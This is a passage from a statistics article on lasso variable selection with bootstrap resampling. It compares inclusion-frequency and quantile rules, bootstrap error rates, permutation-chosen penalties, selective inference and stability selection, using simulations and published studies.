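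Requiring the signs to agree is still an improvement. A variable with a positive coefficient in half the resamples and a negative one in the other half has an inclusion frequency of 100%, even though the direction of its effect is unclear. Velusamy and colleagues' tumour-growth pattern, which passed a 50% inclusion threshold but then appeared to protect patients, shows why direction is worth checking. The requirement also makes the rule usable with least squares and ridge regression, which give practically every variable an inclusion frequency of 100%.

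An example in the documentation of *bolasso*, a CRAN package for the statistics language R, lets us separate the effect of the stricter cut-off from that of the sign requirement. The example fits a lasso to 100 resamples of data on 538 people to predict diabetes from eight measurements, and lists the highest threshold at which each rule keeps each variable. A variable included in a fraction v of the resamples would pass the quantile rule up to a threshold of 2v − 1 if its nonzero coefficients always had the same sign. The third column of the table gives that threshold.

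| Variable | Inclusion frequency | Highest quantile threshold if signs always agreed | Actual highest quantile threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancies, glucose, body mass | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Age | 97% | 94% | 93% |
| Family history | 90% | 80% | 77% |
| Blood pressure | 84% | 68% | 65% |
| Insulin | 78% | 56% | 39% |
| Skin fold thickness | 69% | 38% | 0% |

At a threshold of 95%, the inclusion-frequency rule keeps age and the quantile rule drops it. The stricter cut-off is enough to explain this, since age could not have passed above 94% even if its sign had never changed. The decision is also a close one. With only 100 resamples, a frequency of 97% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a second run might well keep age. (With 5,000 resamples the standard error would be about 0.24 points.)

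Sign changes matter more for insulin and skin fold thickness. The lasso selected insulin in 78% of resamples, but only about 70% of its coefficients had the same sign. It selected skin fold thickness in 69%, and neither sign reached half.

*Model Consistent Lasso Estimation Through the Bootstrap* (Molitor, 2026) documents the current version of the package, which still offers both rules. By default, it keeps variables with an inclusion frequency of at least 95%, and the quantile rule is an option. The package also repeats the cross-validation in every resample by default. A faster setting tunes λ once on the full data and reuses that value, which avoids the problem of copies in different folds but does not account for the uncertainty in λ. In the diabetes example, the faster setting got one more of the 230 test cases wrong. This difference is negligible for prediction and does not show which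 setting selects variables better.

Some researchers state the sign requirement separately. *Socio-ecological factors of health literacy and physical activity*, a study of middle-aged and older Chinese adults, called a variable stable if the lasso selected it in at least 70% of 1,000 resamples and at least 90% of its nonzero coefficients had the same sign. A variable that only just meets both conditions has the same sign in 63% of all resamples. Under the quantile rule, that is enough to exclude zero from a 26% interval, a far looser standard than 95%.

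### Twenty-seven brain networks

Abram and colleagues applied the rules to brain scans of 122 men aged 20 to 40, recruited through Craigslist. Each scan lasted five minutes, during which the men did no task. The researchers divided the brain activity into 27 networks and measured how synchronized the activity within each network was over time. The outcome was a questionnaire score for externalizing, a group of traits and behaviours that includes impulsiveness and past thefts. The 27 measures were all positively correlated with one another, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.77.

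With a 50% inclusion threshold, the rule kept 25 to 27 of the 27 networks, depending on the penalty. Thresholds of 70% to 90% could still leave 15 or more. At 95%, the shortest list had four networks. The 95% quantile rule reduced this to two, both of which include parts of the insula, a region folded deep inside the brain.

Abram and colleagues conclude that the coherence of insula networks predicts externalizing, but the direction depends on the network. Higher coherence went with a higher externalizing score in one network (coefficient 0.32) and a lower score in the other (−0.38), each with the other held fixed.

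The selection of two networks also depends on the type of penalty. The table gives the number of networks that the 95% quantile rule kept under each regression method, and the R² after a least squares refit.

| Regression method | Networks kept (of 27) | R² after refit |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 6 | 0.27 |
| Ridge (w = 0) | 6 | 0.29 |
| Elastic net, w = 0.25 | 5 | 0.23 |
| Elastic net, w = 0.5 or 0.75, and lasso | 2 | 0.12 |

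The cross-validated error was almost identical for all the penalties, so it was no basis for preferring one of these lists to another. Abram and colleagues fixed each value of w beforehand and used the data to choose only λ. A researcher who had happened to choose w = 0.25 would have reported five networks at the same nominal 95% level. The R² values are not a good basis for choosing a list either, because they were calculated on the same 122 men used to select the variables and tend to rise with the number of predictors.

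### A simulation with two real effects

To count mistakes, Abram and colleagues needed data in which they knew the answer. They took the real network measurements and generated artificial scores from

y = 0.3 × (network 7) − 0.4 × (network 14) + noise

so that two networks had an effect and the other 25 had none. They used samples of 30, 60, 90 and 122 people and three levels of noise, and generated 100 datasets for each of the 12 combinations. The largest noise, with a standard deviation of 1, was the closest to the real data.

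With 122 people, the 95% quantile rule selected useless networks less than 5% of the time when combined with the lasso or elastic net, but more than 10% of the time with least squares or ridge. This may be because every exact zero counts against a variable in the sign count, and the lasso produces many zeros. Under least squares or ridge, only a change of sign can count against a variable. At a 50% quantile threshold the gap was wider, with error rates of about 60% for least squares and ridge and at most 30% for the others.

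A 50% inclusion threshold gave false positive rates between 20% and 100%, depending on the network and the penalty. Even the lasso with a threshold of 70% to 80% often selected useless networks. The false positive rates at 50% are a strong case against using that threshold when false positives matter.

The drawback is lower power to detect real effects. With 60 people and the largest noise, both rules at the 95% threshold found each real effect at most 11% of the time. The quantile rule detected them slightly less often than the inclusion-frequency rule at the same threshold, though the gap closed as the noise fell. Abram and colleagues recommend about 100 people for studies of this kind. They also suggest a larger 1 − α for smaller samples. This is presumably a slip, because a higher threshold would lower the power further.

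The low false positive rate is limited evidence that the nominal 5% holds more generally. Abram and colleagues modelled the simulated truth on the two networks that their rule had selected with the lasso, so the simulation tests how the rule performs when the lasso's sparse answer is right, and not when, say, ten networks each have a weak effect. In the datasets with 122 people, every repetition used the same 122 sets of brain measurements and changed only the noise, so the results describe only one pattern of correlations. With 100 repetitions, a measured rate of 5% also has a standard error of about two percentage points.

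The problem is also low-dimensional, with 122 people and 27 predictors. Even a typical resample contains about 77 different people, so least squares still has a unique solution. In a study of 6,000 genes in 100 patients, least squares would have no unique solution, and the lasso could select at most about 63 genes in a typical resample, one for each distinct patient. The average inclusion frequency across genes could then be no higher than about 1%, compared with well over 50% for most of the brain networks. We therefore can't assume that the simulation's error rates apply to a problem like that.

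## Does the error rate set in advance hold in practice?

A 95% quantile rule should select a useless variable 5% of the time, but in the worked example with 100 uncorrelated predictors, it does so about 0.08% of the time.

### The true level depends on the penalty

Suppose λ stays fixed at 1.40 standard errors, the best value for prediction in that example. A resampled lasso coefficient is positive only if its least squares estimate exceeds λ, and the quantile rule requires at least 97.5% of the coefficients to have the same sign. The original estimate must therefore be at least 1.96 standard errors beyond λ, or 1.40 + 1.96 = 3.36 standard errors from zero. The estimate for a useless variable is at least that far from zero with probability 2Φ(−3.36), or about 0.08%.

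Like the example itself, this is a direct calculation and not a published result. It treats the resampled estimates as normal and ignores the chance correlations that resampling creates between predictors. In general, the true type I error rate is

2Φ(−(t + z))

where t is λ in standard errors and z is the usual two-sided cut-off for the nominal level, 1.96 for 5%. The table applies this to the four penalties from the earlier example, in which the real effects are five standard errors in size.

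| λ, in standard errors | Estimate needed to pass the 95% quantile rule | True type I error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | 1.96 | 5% | 99.9% |
| 1.40 (best prediction) | 3.36 | 0.08% | 95% |
| 1.96 | 3.92 | 0.009% | 86% |
| 3.48 | 5.44 | below 0.00001% | 33% |

Setting α = 0.05 fixes z but not t. If cross-validation chooses λ, the true error rate depends on which λ predicts best in that dataset, so two studies with the same nominal rate can have very different true rates. At λ = 1.40 standard errors, a researcher would need a 42% interval to get a true rate of 5%. Above 1.96 standard errors, no interval would give a true rate of 5%, because the original lasso fit already drops more than 95% of the useless variables.

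An error rate below the nominal one reduces power. The loss is small for effects of five standard errors. For effects half that size, the rule would find each one only 19% of the time at λ = 1.40, compared with 71% for a test with an actual error rate of 5%.

The formula doesn't apply exactly to Abram and colleagues' procedure, which retunes λ in every resample. But it is consistent with the direction of their simulation results, where the 95% rule selected fewer useless networks with the lasso than with least squares.

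### Why the bootstrap misjudges a useless variable

The bootstrap treats an estimate as the true value and measures how refits vary around it. For a simple average this causes little error, because the spread is about the same whatever the true value is. The lasso behaves differently when the true coefficient is exactly zero, so even a small error in the original estimate matters.

In the worked example, again with λ at 1.40 standard errors, the lasso would set a useless variable's coefficient to exactly zero in 84% of fresh datasets. In resamples of a single dataset, it would do so about 65% of the time if the original least squares estimate is one standard error from zero, and 27% of the time if the estimate is two standard errors away.

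Knight and Fu (2000), in *Asymptotics for Lasso-Type Estimators*, worked out how the bootstrapped lasso behaves in large samples. Write u for √n times the error of a lasso coefficient. When the true coefficient is zero, the penalty adds a term proportional to |u| to the quantity that the lasso minimises, so the error is often exactly zero. In the bootstrap version that term becomes |u + U|, where U is √n times the error of the estimate used in place of the true coefficient. U is random and doesn't shrink as n grows, so if even one true coefficient is zero, the bootstrap distribution doesn't converge to the correct distribution or to any other fixed one. This problem doesn't arise when every true coefficient is nonzero, but then there are no variables to remove.

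Knight and Fu's argument concerned the residual bootstrap, which keeps each person's predictors and makes new outcomes by adding randomly drawn residuals to the fitted values. Abram and colleagues instead use the pairs bootstrap, which draws whole people. Chatterjee and Lahiri (2010), in *Asymptotic properties of the residual bootstrap for lasso estimators*, rigorously proved Knight and Fu's argument. Hall, Lee and Park make a similar point about choosing penalties, writing that conventional algorithms are "confused by small errors" in estimates of parameters whose true values are zero.

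An obvious repair is to set coefficients below a threshold to exactly zero before generating the new outcomes. Chatterjee and Lahiri (2011), in *Bootstrapping Lasso Estimators*, developed this into a modified residual bootstrap. The threshold has to shrink as the sample grows, but more slowly than the standard error, so that it eventually removes all the useless coefficients and keeps all the real ones. In a finite sample, it can also remove a weak real effect. Knight and Fu had already warned that a repair of this sort "may cause more problems in practice than it solves".

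### Changing the penalty and the resampling

Another approach is to replace the lasso with the adaptive lasso, which first estimates every coefficient and then divides each variable's penalty by a power of its estimate's absolute size. Variables with small initial estimates are therefore penalised heavily, and those with large ones lightly. With a suitable λ and a fixed number of variables, the probability that the adaptive lasso selects the right set tends to 1 as the sample grows, and it estimates the real coefficients as precisely as least squares would if the real variables were known in advance.

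Minnier, Tian and Cai (2011) proposed a perturbation bootstrap for the adaptive lasso, which gives each person a random weight in the fit instead of drawing people with replacement. *Perturbation Bootstrap in Adaptive Lasso* (Das, Gregory and Lahiri, 2017) showed that this version centres its refits incorrectly, which keeps its error from shrinking faster than 1/√n. The paper's modified version multiplies each residual by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, adds the result to the fitted value, and refits the adaptive lasso to these new outcomes. Its error shrinks faster than 1/√n, even with more variables than people. When there are at least as many people as variables, adding a bias correction reduces the error to order 1/n.

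These proofs assume that the smallest real effect, if it shrinks as the sample grows, does so more slowly than n^(−1/4). The standard error shrinks like n^(−1/2), so every real effect eventually becomes many standard errors in size, and the proofs don't cover the harder case of effects that stay within a few standard errors of zero. Das, Chatterjee and Lahiri (2019), in *Higher Order Refinements by Bootstrap in Lasso and other Penalized Regression Methods*, extended the theory to a wider group of penalties, including the lasso, provided that the method selects the right variables with probability tending to 1. Leng and colleagues showed that a lasso tuned for prediction doesn't meet that condition.

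Cai and Lee, in *Bootstrap Methods for Lasso-Type Estimators Under A Moving-Parameter Framework*, studied the case without such a gap between real and useless variables. They found that the bootstraps they considered, including those for the adaptive lasso, can't estimate the distribution reliably for all possible coefficients at once, and are least reliable when some coefficients lie close to zero. However large the sample, the intervals are wrong for some weak effects, and a researcher can't tell from the data whether their own variables have such effects.

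### Many predictors and not many more people

The bootstrap can also fail in regression without a penalty. In *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, El Karoui and Purdom (2016) tested it on least squares and on robust regression, which gives less weight to outliers. They simulated 500 observations of normally distributed data and checked only whether the bootstrap gave a correct 95% interval for a single coefficient.

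The residual bootstrap's intervals were too narrow. With 0.3 predictors per observation, they missed the true value 10% to 15% of the time, and with 0.5 they missed it about 20% of the time. A model with many predictors fits some of the noise, so its residuals are smaller than the true errors. For least squares, the residuals' variance is 1 − p/n times that of the true errors, where p is the number of predictors and n is the number of observations. Scaling the residuals up corrects this for least squares but not for robust regression.

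The pairs bootstrap had the opposite problem. At 0.5 predictors per observation, its 95% intervals were 80% wider than necessary, so they almost always contained the true value. A resample of 500 people contains only about 316 different people, and a model with 250 predictors is much less stable when fitted to 316 people than to 500. At 0.3 predictors per observation, the bootstrap overestimated the variance by a factor of about 1.3, which by a normal approximation reduces a nominal 5% error rate to about 2.5%.

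El Karoui and Purdom could restore the correct error rate by making the random weights less variable, which gave rates between 5.1% and 6.1%. But the right amount of variability depends on how the predictors are distributed, and a slightly wrong setting made the estimated variance about 30% too large. El Karoui and Purdom doubt that any resampling method will work for all such problems.

The worked example has 0.25 predictors per observation and Abram and colleagues' brain data have 0.22, so neither is safely outside this range. For the lasso, which uses only some of the predictors in each fit, these figures are at most a rough guide. They also don't explain Abram and colleagues' least squares results, where a pairs bootstrap should have selected useless networks slightly less often than the rate set in advance but selected them more than 10% of the time. It is not clear why the two simulations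 gave different results.

### Five real variants among 20,000

Arbet, McGue and colleagues (2017), in *Resampling-based tests for Lasso in genome-wide association studies*, measured the error rates directly in a problem with far more variables than people. A genome-wide association study looks for genetic variants related to a trait, and may test hundreds of thousands of them. In the first simulation, each dataset contained 600 people, five variants that each explained about 2% of the variation in the trait, and between 0 and 20,000 variants with no effect on it. The researchers generated 300 datasets for each setting and tested every variant at α = 0.01.

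Their residual bootstrap used ten-fold cross-validation to choose λ once and kept it fixed in the resamples. They compared it with a method that sets λ by permutation:

1. Shuffle the outcomes among the people, so that no variant has any real relation to the trait.
2. Fit the lasso to the shuffled data and find the λ at which a share α of all the coefficients are nonzero.
3. Repeat many times and average the values of λ.
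4. Fit the lasso to the original data at that average λ and keep every variable with a nonzero coefficient.

With 20,005 variants and α = 0.01, step 2 searches for the λ that selects 200 of them. All 200 are false selections by construction, so the same λ should select about 1% of the useless variants in the real data. The method needs neither cross-validation nor a bootstrap.

| Useless variants | Average λ from cross-validation | Bootstrap: false positive rate | Bootstrap: power | Permutation: false positive rate | Permutation: power |
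|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.048 | 1.37% | 85.9% | 0.80% | 83.1% |
| 300 | 0.076 | 1.06% | 84.7% | 0.81% | 84.1% |
| 900 | 0.089 | 0.89% | 83.3% | 0.83% | 85.7% |
| 20,000 | 0.136 | 0.12% | 55.5% | 0.95% | 84.1% |

The bootstrap's error rate starts above the nominal 1% and ends far below it, while its power falls by more than a third. The permutation method stays slightly below 1% throughout and loses no power.

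Arbet and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in power at 20,000 variants mainly to cross-validation. Adding irrelevant variants adds noise to exclude, so the λ that predicts best rises almost to 0.15, the size of the real coefficients. Even if they had counted every nonzero lasso coefficient as a discovery, power would have stayed below 60%. A permutation test that used the same cross-validated λ did just as badly, with 56.0% power.

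A rough calculation supports this explanation. Unlike the quantile rule, their bootstrap interval reflects the quantiles of the resampled coefficients around the original lasso coefficient, which cancels out the shrinkage when predictors are uncorrelated. In that case, a variable passes if its least squares estimate is larger than both λ and 2.58 standard errors, the usual cut-off for a 1% test. With 600 people, the standard error is about 0.041. With 45 useless variants, λ is only 1.2 standard errors, so the 1% test is the stricter cut-off. With 20,000, λ is 3.3 standard errors and becomes the stricter one, which gives a false positive rate of about 0.09% and a power of about 63%, not far from the simulated 0.12% and 55.5%.

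The quantile rule would do much worse here because it adds the two cut-offs. By the same approximation, it would find each real variant about 47% of the time with 45 useless variants and about 1% of the time with 20,000. Nobody seems to have run this comparison, but the approximation suggests that we can infer little about a study with thousands of predictors from a good result with 27.

The cause of the slightly high 1.37% rate is less certain. Arbet and colleagues suggest that it comes from the inconsistency that Chatterjee and Lahiri proved. Residuals that are too small could be another reason. With 50 predictors and 600 people, they would raise a 1% rate to about 1.4% for least squares, though the effect should be weaker for the lasso.

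Thresholding made almost no difference. Arbet and colleagues tried five thresholds from 0.001 to 0.05, and with 20,000 useless variants the power stayed between 55.5% and 55.9%. Above 0.05, the bootstrap distribution collapsed to zero. Thresholding's small effect is unsurprising if the main problem is the size of λ, which thresholding doesn't change.

The justification for the permutation method assumes independent variants and normal noise, and the method may be too strict when variants are correlated. Shuffling also leaves the real variants' contribution in the outcomes as extra noise, which probably explains why the error rate is a little below 1%. Ayers and Cordell originally proposed a single shuffle, which gives a much less stable λ than averaging over many. With 45 useless variants, averaging reduced the standard deviation of λ from 0.0165 to 0.0041 and the false positive rate from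 1.21% to 0.80%.

### From a rate to a list

Even with the error rate held at 0.95%, there are enough variants to produce many false selections. The next table converts the rates into expected numbers of selections.

| Useless variants | Method | False selections | True selections (of 5) | Share of selections that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Residual bootstrap | 0.6 | 4.3 | 13% |
| 45 | Permutation-chosen λ | 0.4 | 4.2 | 8% |
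| 20,000 | Residual bootstrap | 24 | 2.8 | 90% |
| 20,000 | Permutation-chosen λ | 190 | 4.2 | 98% |

With 45 useless variants, either list would be worth following up. With 20,000, the method that controls its error rate correctly selects 190 useless variants and four real ones. The bootstrap's list looks better only because its true error rate is about an eighth of the one set in advance, and as a result it misses almost half of the real variants. A per-variable error rate therefore needs a correction for the number of variables tested. Arbet and colleagues deliberately did not address this problem.

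Their permutation method can make the correction with a small change. Holding the family-wise error rate at about 5% means allowing one false selection in every 20 shuffled datasets. The researcher shuffles the outcomes 20 times, records the λ at which the first variable enters each time, and uses the largest of the 20. (Averaging over repetitions of this again makes λ more stable.)

With 20,005 variants, the correction raises the cut-off from 2.58 to about 4.7 standard errors. By a normal approximation, each real variant in the simulation would then have only about a 15% chance of passing, so the list would contain fewer than one of the five on average. Raising the power to 80% would take roughly 1,400 people instead of 600. Controlling the false discovery rate instead would help little, because the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold stays close to Bonferroni's when so few variables pass.

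Correcting bootstrap intervals for many variables is also difficult in practice because it requires many resamples. A Bonferroni correction for 100 variables uses the 0.025% and 99.975% quantiles, and only 1.25 of 5,000 resampled coefficients are expected to lie beyond each. For 20,005 variables, a researcher would need about 800,000 resamples to expect one coefficient beyond each quantile.

Correcting the nominal level may also be the wrong adjustment, because the true level differs from it. In the worked example with λ at 1.40 standard errors, the uncorrected 95% quantile rule has a 7% chance of making any false selection among the 95 useless variables, which is close to family-wise control, though only by accident. Adding a Bonferroni correction would raise the cut-off to 4.88 standard errors and reduce the power from 95% to 55%.

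The same uncertainty affects Abram and colleagues' brain study. If their rule had a 5% error rate, it would select 1.35 of 27 useless networks on average, so selecting two would be weak evidence. If the true rate were closer to 0.1%, selecting two would be strong evidence. The nominal level doesn't distinguish between these cases, but repeating the analysis on shuffled questionnaire scores would.

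### What should the interval cover?

The quantile rule derives its nominal error rate from an interval's coverage, the probability that the interval contains the true coefficient. *Asymptotic Theory of $K$-fold Cross-validation in Lasso and the validity of Bootstrap* (2025) gives encouraging coverage results for bootstrap intervals from a lasso whose penalty is chosen by cross-validation. In simulations with 25 coefficients and constant noise, one-sided 90% intervals for four real effects contained the true coefficient 75% to 82% of the time with 30 observations, and 88% to 91% with 100. These simulations were small and always had more observations than variables, so they don't contradict what Arbet and colleagues found with 20,000 variants.

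Statisticians also disagree about what coverage such an interval should have. Classically, a 95% interval should contain the true coefficient 95% of the time, whatever that coefficient is. Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, argue that this doesn't suit a method that deliberately shrinks its estimates. They propose average coverage, which requires only that 95% of all the intervals in a model contain their coefficients, so coverage can be above 95% for some coefficients and below it for others.

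These standards can give very different results. In the worked example, with λ at 1.40 standard errors, the 95% bootstrap interval covers a useless variable's coefficient of zero 99.9% of the time but a nonzero coefficient only about 71% of the time. Average coverage is still 98.5%, above the nominal 95%, because 95 of the 100 variables are useless.

Harris and Breheny expected the bootstrap to achieve average coverage because its results often resemble those of a Bayesian analysis. They found that its coverage falls short, and that the shortfall grows with the number of variables, because resampling adds bias. The lasso shrinks a single coefficient by λ divided by the predictor's variance, which changes from resample to resample. If the variance is 0.8 in half of the resamples and 1.2 in the other half, it averages 1, but the average shrinkage is λ × (1/0.8 + 1/1.2)/2, or about 1.04λ. On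 average, the resampled coefficients are therefore even closer to zero than those in the original lasso fit.

They instead offer an interval that treats the lasso penalty as a prior belief about each coefficient and combines it with the data, given the other selected variables. In a simulation whose coefficients matched that prior, the interval's average coverage was almost exactly the nominal 80%. When only ten coefficients were nonzero, it covered the zeros 96% of the time and the largest effects only 33%.

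Low coverage of large effects is a serious objection, since these are usually the effects people care about. Harris and Breheny reply that the lasso estimates have the same bias, and that anyone concerned about it should use a penalty that shrinks large coefficients less. One such penalty raised the coverage of the largest effects to 69%. They also point out that the alternatives can behave oddly. The de-sparsified lasso, which removes the shrinkage before computing intervals, took over six hours on data from 120 rats and 18,975 genes, and 981 of its intervals didn't contain the lasso's own estimate. A follow-up, *Alternative Likelihood Approximations for High-Dimensional Intervals for Lasso* (2025), constructs intervals that always contain the lasso estimate.

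That may be a good reason to report such intervals next to lasso estimates, but it doesn't make them suitable for selecting variables. The type I error rate depends only on how often the interval covers a true coefficient of zero. In the simulation with ten real effects, an interval with a nominal error rate of 20% would have selected about 4% of the useless variables. Because average coverage can be exactly right while the error rate is far from its nominal level, a researcher who wants to set the error rate in advance still needs an interval that meets the classical standard, at least for coefficients of zero.

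Selective inference changes the quantity being estimated. It calculates intervals only for the variables that the lasso selected, and takes that selection into account. *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (Kammer, Dunkler and colleagues, 2022) explains that these intervals are for the coefficients of the selected model, not the full one. If the lasso drops a real variable, a useless variable correlated with it can have a nonzero coefficient in the selected model, and an interval for the useless variable that excludes zero is then correct. In the paper's simulations, coverage was usually acceptable but didn't always reach the nominal 90%. The paper still recommends the method in most cases, though not with the adaptive lasso.

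*Model-based bootstrap inference for Cox models after Lasso selection* (Schemet, Groll and Friedrich-Welz, 2026) takes a similar approach to survival times. It runs the lasso once, refits the selected variables without a penalty, and simulates new datasets from the refitted model. It then refits the same variables in each simulated dataset without rerunning the lasso. In several settings with small or moderate samples, the resulting percentile intervals had better coverage than simpler ones based on a bootstrap standard error. The proof requires the lasso to select exactly the right variables with probability tending to 1. Because the selection stays fixed, the intervals measure how precisely the chosen coefficients are estimated, but not how often a useless variable gets chosen.

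## Can cross-validation be dropped altogether?

A bootstrap analysis of the lasso can cross-validate once and use the same penalty λ in every resample, or cross-validate again inside each resample. Either way, prediction error determines the penalty. A third option is to drop cross-validation and either base the penalty on the noise or fix the number of variables that each fit may select.

### Cross-validating once or in every resample

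*The use of vector bootstrapping to improve variable selection precision* (Laurin, Boomsma and Lubke, 2016) compared the first two designs on simulated genetic data. Each dataset had 2,500 people and 100 predictors, only one of which had an effect. A predictor passed if the ordinary cross-validated lasso selected it and its 95% bootstrap interval, from 1,000 resamples, excluded zero. This is the quantile rule applied after a screening step.

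Their main measure was precision, the share of selected predictors that are real, averaged over 2,500 datasets. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Variance explained by the real predictor | Method | Precision | Real predictor missed | Precision when found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Plain lasso | 0.37 | 1% | 0.38 |
| 1% | Bootstrap, λ fixed | 0.83 | 15% | 0.98 |
| 1% | Bootstrap, λ re-chosen | 0.85 | 4% | 0.89 |
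| 0.33% | Plain lasso | 0.20 | 38% | 0.33 |
| 0.33% | Bootstrap, λ fixed | 0.15 | 84% | 0.97 |
| 0.33% | Bootstrap, λ re-chosen | 0.34 | 61% | 0.86 |

Re-choosing λ improves power but also produces more false selections. It has higher average precision than a fixed λ, which for the weaker effect scores below even no bootstrap at all. However, Laurin and colleagues scored an empty selection as zero precision, even though it contains no mistakes. With only one real predictor, a list has nonzero precision only if it includes that predictor, so dividing the average precision by the share of datasets in which the method found the predictor gives the average precision of the lists that include it. On that measure, the fixed λ is more precise for both effects.

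A simulation with five real predictors fits this reading, since empty lists matter less there. Fixing λ gave a precision of 0.95 and missed 58% of the real predictors, while re-choosing λ gave a precision of 0.90 and missed 46%. The plain lasso missed only 20%, but its precision was 0.36.

Laurin and colleagues expected re-choosing λ to make the selection stricter, because it adds a source of variation and so widens the intervals. The intervals did widen, to about three times the length for the 0.33% effect, but the selection became looser because the penalties were smaller. The median λ was 0.045 (about 2.2 standard errors) when they tuned it on the original data and 0.018 (about 0.9 standard errors) when they tuned it inside the resamples. To pass the quantile rule, a predictor needs an estimate 1.96 standard errors above λ, which is 4.2 standard errors in the first case and 2.9 in the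 second. The real effect was 2.9 standard errors in size, so this rough calculation predicts miss rates of 91% and 50%, not far from the 84% and 61% in the table.

Laurin and colleagues didn't explain why λ fell by more than half. The probable cause is that copies of one person can fall into different folds, the flaw already noted in Abram and colleagues' procedure. Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix (2014), in *Pitfalls of hypothesis tests and model selection on bootstrap samples*, tested this for gradient boosting, which builds a model in many small steps, each making it more complex. Cross-validation chose considerably more steps on a resample than on the original data. When they put all copies of a person into the same fold, the excess disappeared. They didn't test the lasso, but the effect there should be similar.

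Anyone who tunes λ by cross-validation inside bootstrap resamples should therefore keep all copies of an observation in the same fold. In Laurin and colleagues' simulation, this would probably have raised λ and reduced the nested design's extra power.

### Setting the penalty from the noise

Suppose that no predictor has any effect, so the outcome is pure noise. Each predictor still has some chance correlation with the noise, and the largest of these is

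maxⱼ |(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢⱼεᵢ|

The lasso selects at least one variable if and only if λ is smaller than this. Wu and Wang describe the resulting general principle of choosing the smallest λ that exceeds the largest noise correlation with probability 1 − α, which does not use prediction error.

Nobody observes the noise, which makes λ difficult to choose. If the noise is normal with a known standard deviation σ, a safe λ for standardised predictors is (σ/√n)Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2p), where Φ⁻¹ gives the normal cut-off for a probability. In the worked example, with n = 400 observations and p = 100 predictors, α = 0.05 makes this 0.174, the Bonferroni threshold from the earlier table. The square-root lasso replaces the average squared error in the lasso formula with its square root, so the choice of λ no longer depends on σ.

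The Bonferroni threshold is too strict when predictors are correlated. In the extreme case of 100 copies of one predictor there is only one noise correlation to exceed, and 1.96 standard errors would do instead of 3.48. The multiplier bootstrap takes these correlations into account by simulating the noise. The version in Chetverikov (2024), in *Tuning Parameter Selection in Econometrics*, has four steps:

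1. Fit a preliminary lasso with a deliberately large λ, from a formula like the one above that uses the outcomes in place of the noise.
2. Calculate the residuals, which stand in for the noise.
3. Multiply each person's residual by a random number from the standard normal distribution, and record the largest correlation between a predictor and the result. Repeat many times and find the 1 − α quantile of the recorded values.
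4. Multiply that quantile by a constant c slightly above 1, and refit the lasso with the result as λ.

The random multipliers break any relation between the predictors and the residuals but leave the correlations among the predictors intact. Arbet and colleagues' permutation method does something similar by shuffling the outcomes, which contain more of the real effects than the residuals do.

*High-Dimensional Data Bootstrap* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2022) reviews the proof that this kind of bootstrap works for the maximum of many averages, even with far more variables than people and any pattern of correlation. The approximation error shrinks as log⁵(pn)/n shrinks, but much more slowly. For 400 people and 100 predictors, log⁵(pn) is about 130,000, so the bound is not informative at ordinary sample sizes unless its unknown constants are tiny, and the evidence there has to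 come from simulations.

Chetverikov repeats the recommendation to set c = 1.1 and α = 0.1/log(max(n, p)). These settings give λ ≈ 0.207 in the worked example, where the predictors are uncorrelated and the bootstrap should roughly match the formula. By the same calculations as before, the lasso would then select almost no useless variables and find each real one about 80% of the time. Its extra prediction error would be about 0.21, which is four times the lowest achievable value and not much better than least squares. Chetverikov notes that in simulations the lasso often estimates best with c below 1, where the theory no longer applies.

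The theory guarantees accurate coefficients. The known bound on the total error grows with the square root of log p, whereas the bound for a cross-validated lasso grows with log p, though the cross-validated lasso may do better than its bound. The theory does not rule out false selections. If no variable has an effect, the probability of selecting anything is at most about α. But when some effects are real, shrinkage noise can still let in useless variables that are correlated with the real ones, no matter how well λ covers the ordinary noise.

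The preliminary fit also needs its own penalty. Lederer and Vogt (2020), in *Estimating the Lasso's Effective Noise*, give a bootstrap estimate of the same quantiles that needs no further tuning parameter. For models such as logistic regression, where the outcome is yes or no, Chetverikov and Sørensen (2021), in *Analytic and Bootstrap-after-Cross-Validation Methods*, use cross-validation only for the preliminary fit, estimate the noise from that fit, and then set the final λ by the bootstrap. In their simulations, an older formula with good theoretical support gave penalties so large that every coefficient was zero. Their method did much better than that formula, and cross-validation did not consistently beat their method.

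All of these methods assume independent observations. If the data consist of groups of ten identical observations, the correct λ is √10 (about 3.2) times the one a researcher would get by ignoring the groups.

### Stability selection

A researcher can also leave λ unspecified and fix the number of variables that each fit selects. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed the following procedure:

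1. Draw half of the observations at random, without replacement.
2. Lower λ from a very large value until q variables have entered the lasso, and record them.
3. Repeat about 100 times.
4. Keep every variable whose inclusion frequency is at least π, for example 90%.

They proved that the expected number of false selections is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With p = 1,000 variables, π = 0.9 and q = 28, this is 784/800, or about one false selection. The formula doesn't require an estimate of the noise, which is an advantage when there are more variables than people and the noise is hard to estimate.

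The bound is easiest to derive if each random half is paired with the half left over:

1. On one half of the data, the lasso selects q of the p variables. If all useless variables are equally likely to be selected, and the lasso does no worse than random guessing, each useless variable is selected with probability at most q/p. In the example this is 2.8%.
2. The two halves contain different people, so their selections are independent. Both halves select a given useless variable with probability at most (q/p)², or 0.078%.
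3. If the variable has an inclusion frequency of at least π, it is missing from at most a share 1 − π of the halves. Both halves must then select it in at least a share 2π − 1 of the splits, here 80%.
4. A share that averages at most 0.078% can reach 80% with probability at most 0.078/80, or about 0.1%. (This is Markov's inequality.)
5. Adding this up over at most 1,000 useless variables gives about one false selection.

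A family-wise error rate of 5% requires a bound of 0.05 instead of 1, which lowers q to 6. Each fit then selects only six variables, so at most six can reach a frequency of 90%. A researcher who expects twenty real effects would have to accept a weaker guarantee.

Step 1 contains both assumptions, and the one about equal probabilities is harder to satisfy. It holds if the useless variables are independent of everything else, or if they are all equally correlated with each other and have no special relation to the real ones. It fails if one useless variable is a near-copy of a real one. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the assumption is not guaranteed to hold for real data, though the bound held up well in their numerical examples.

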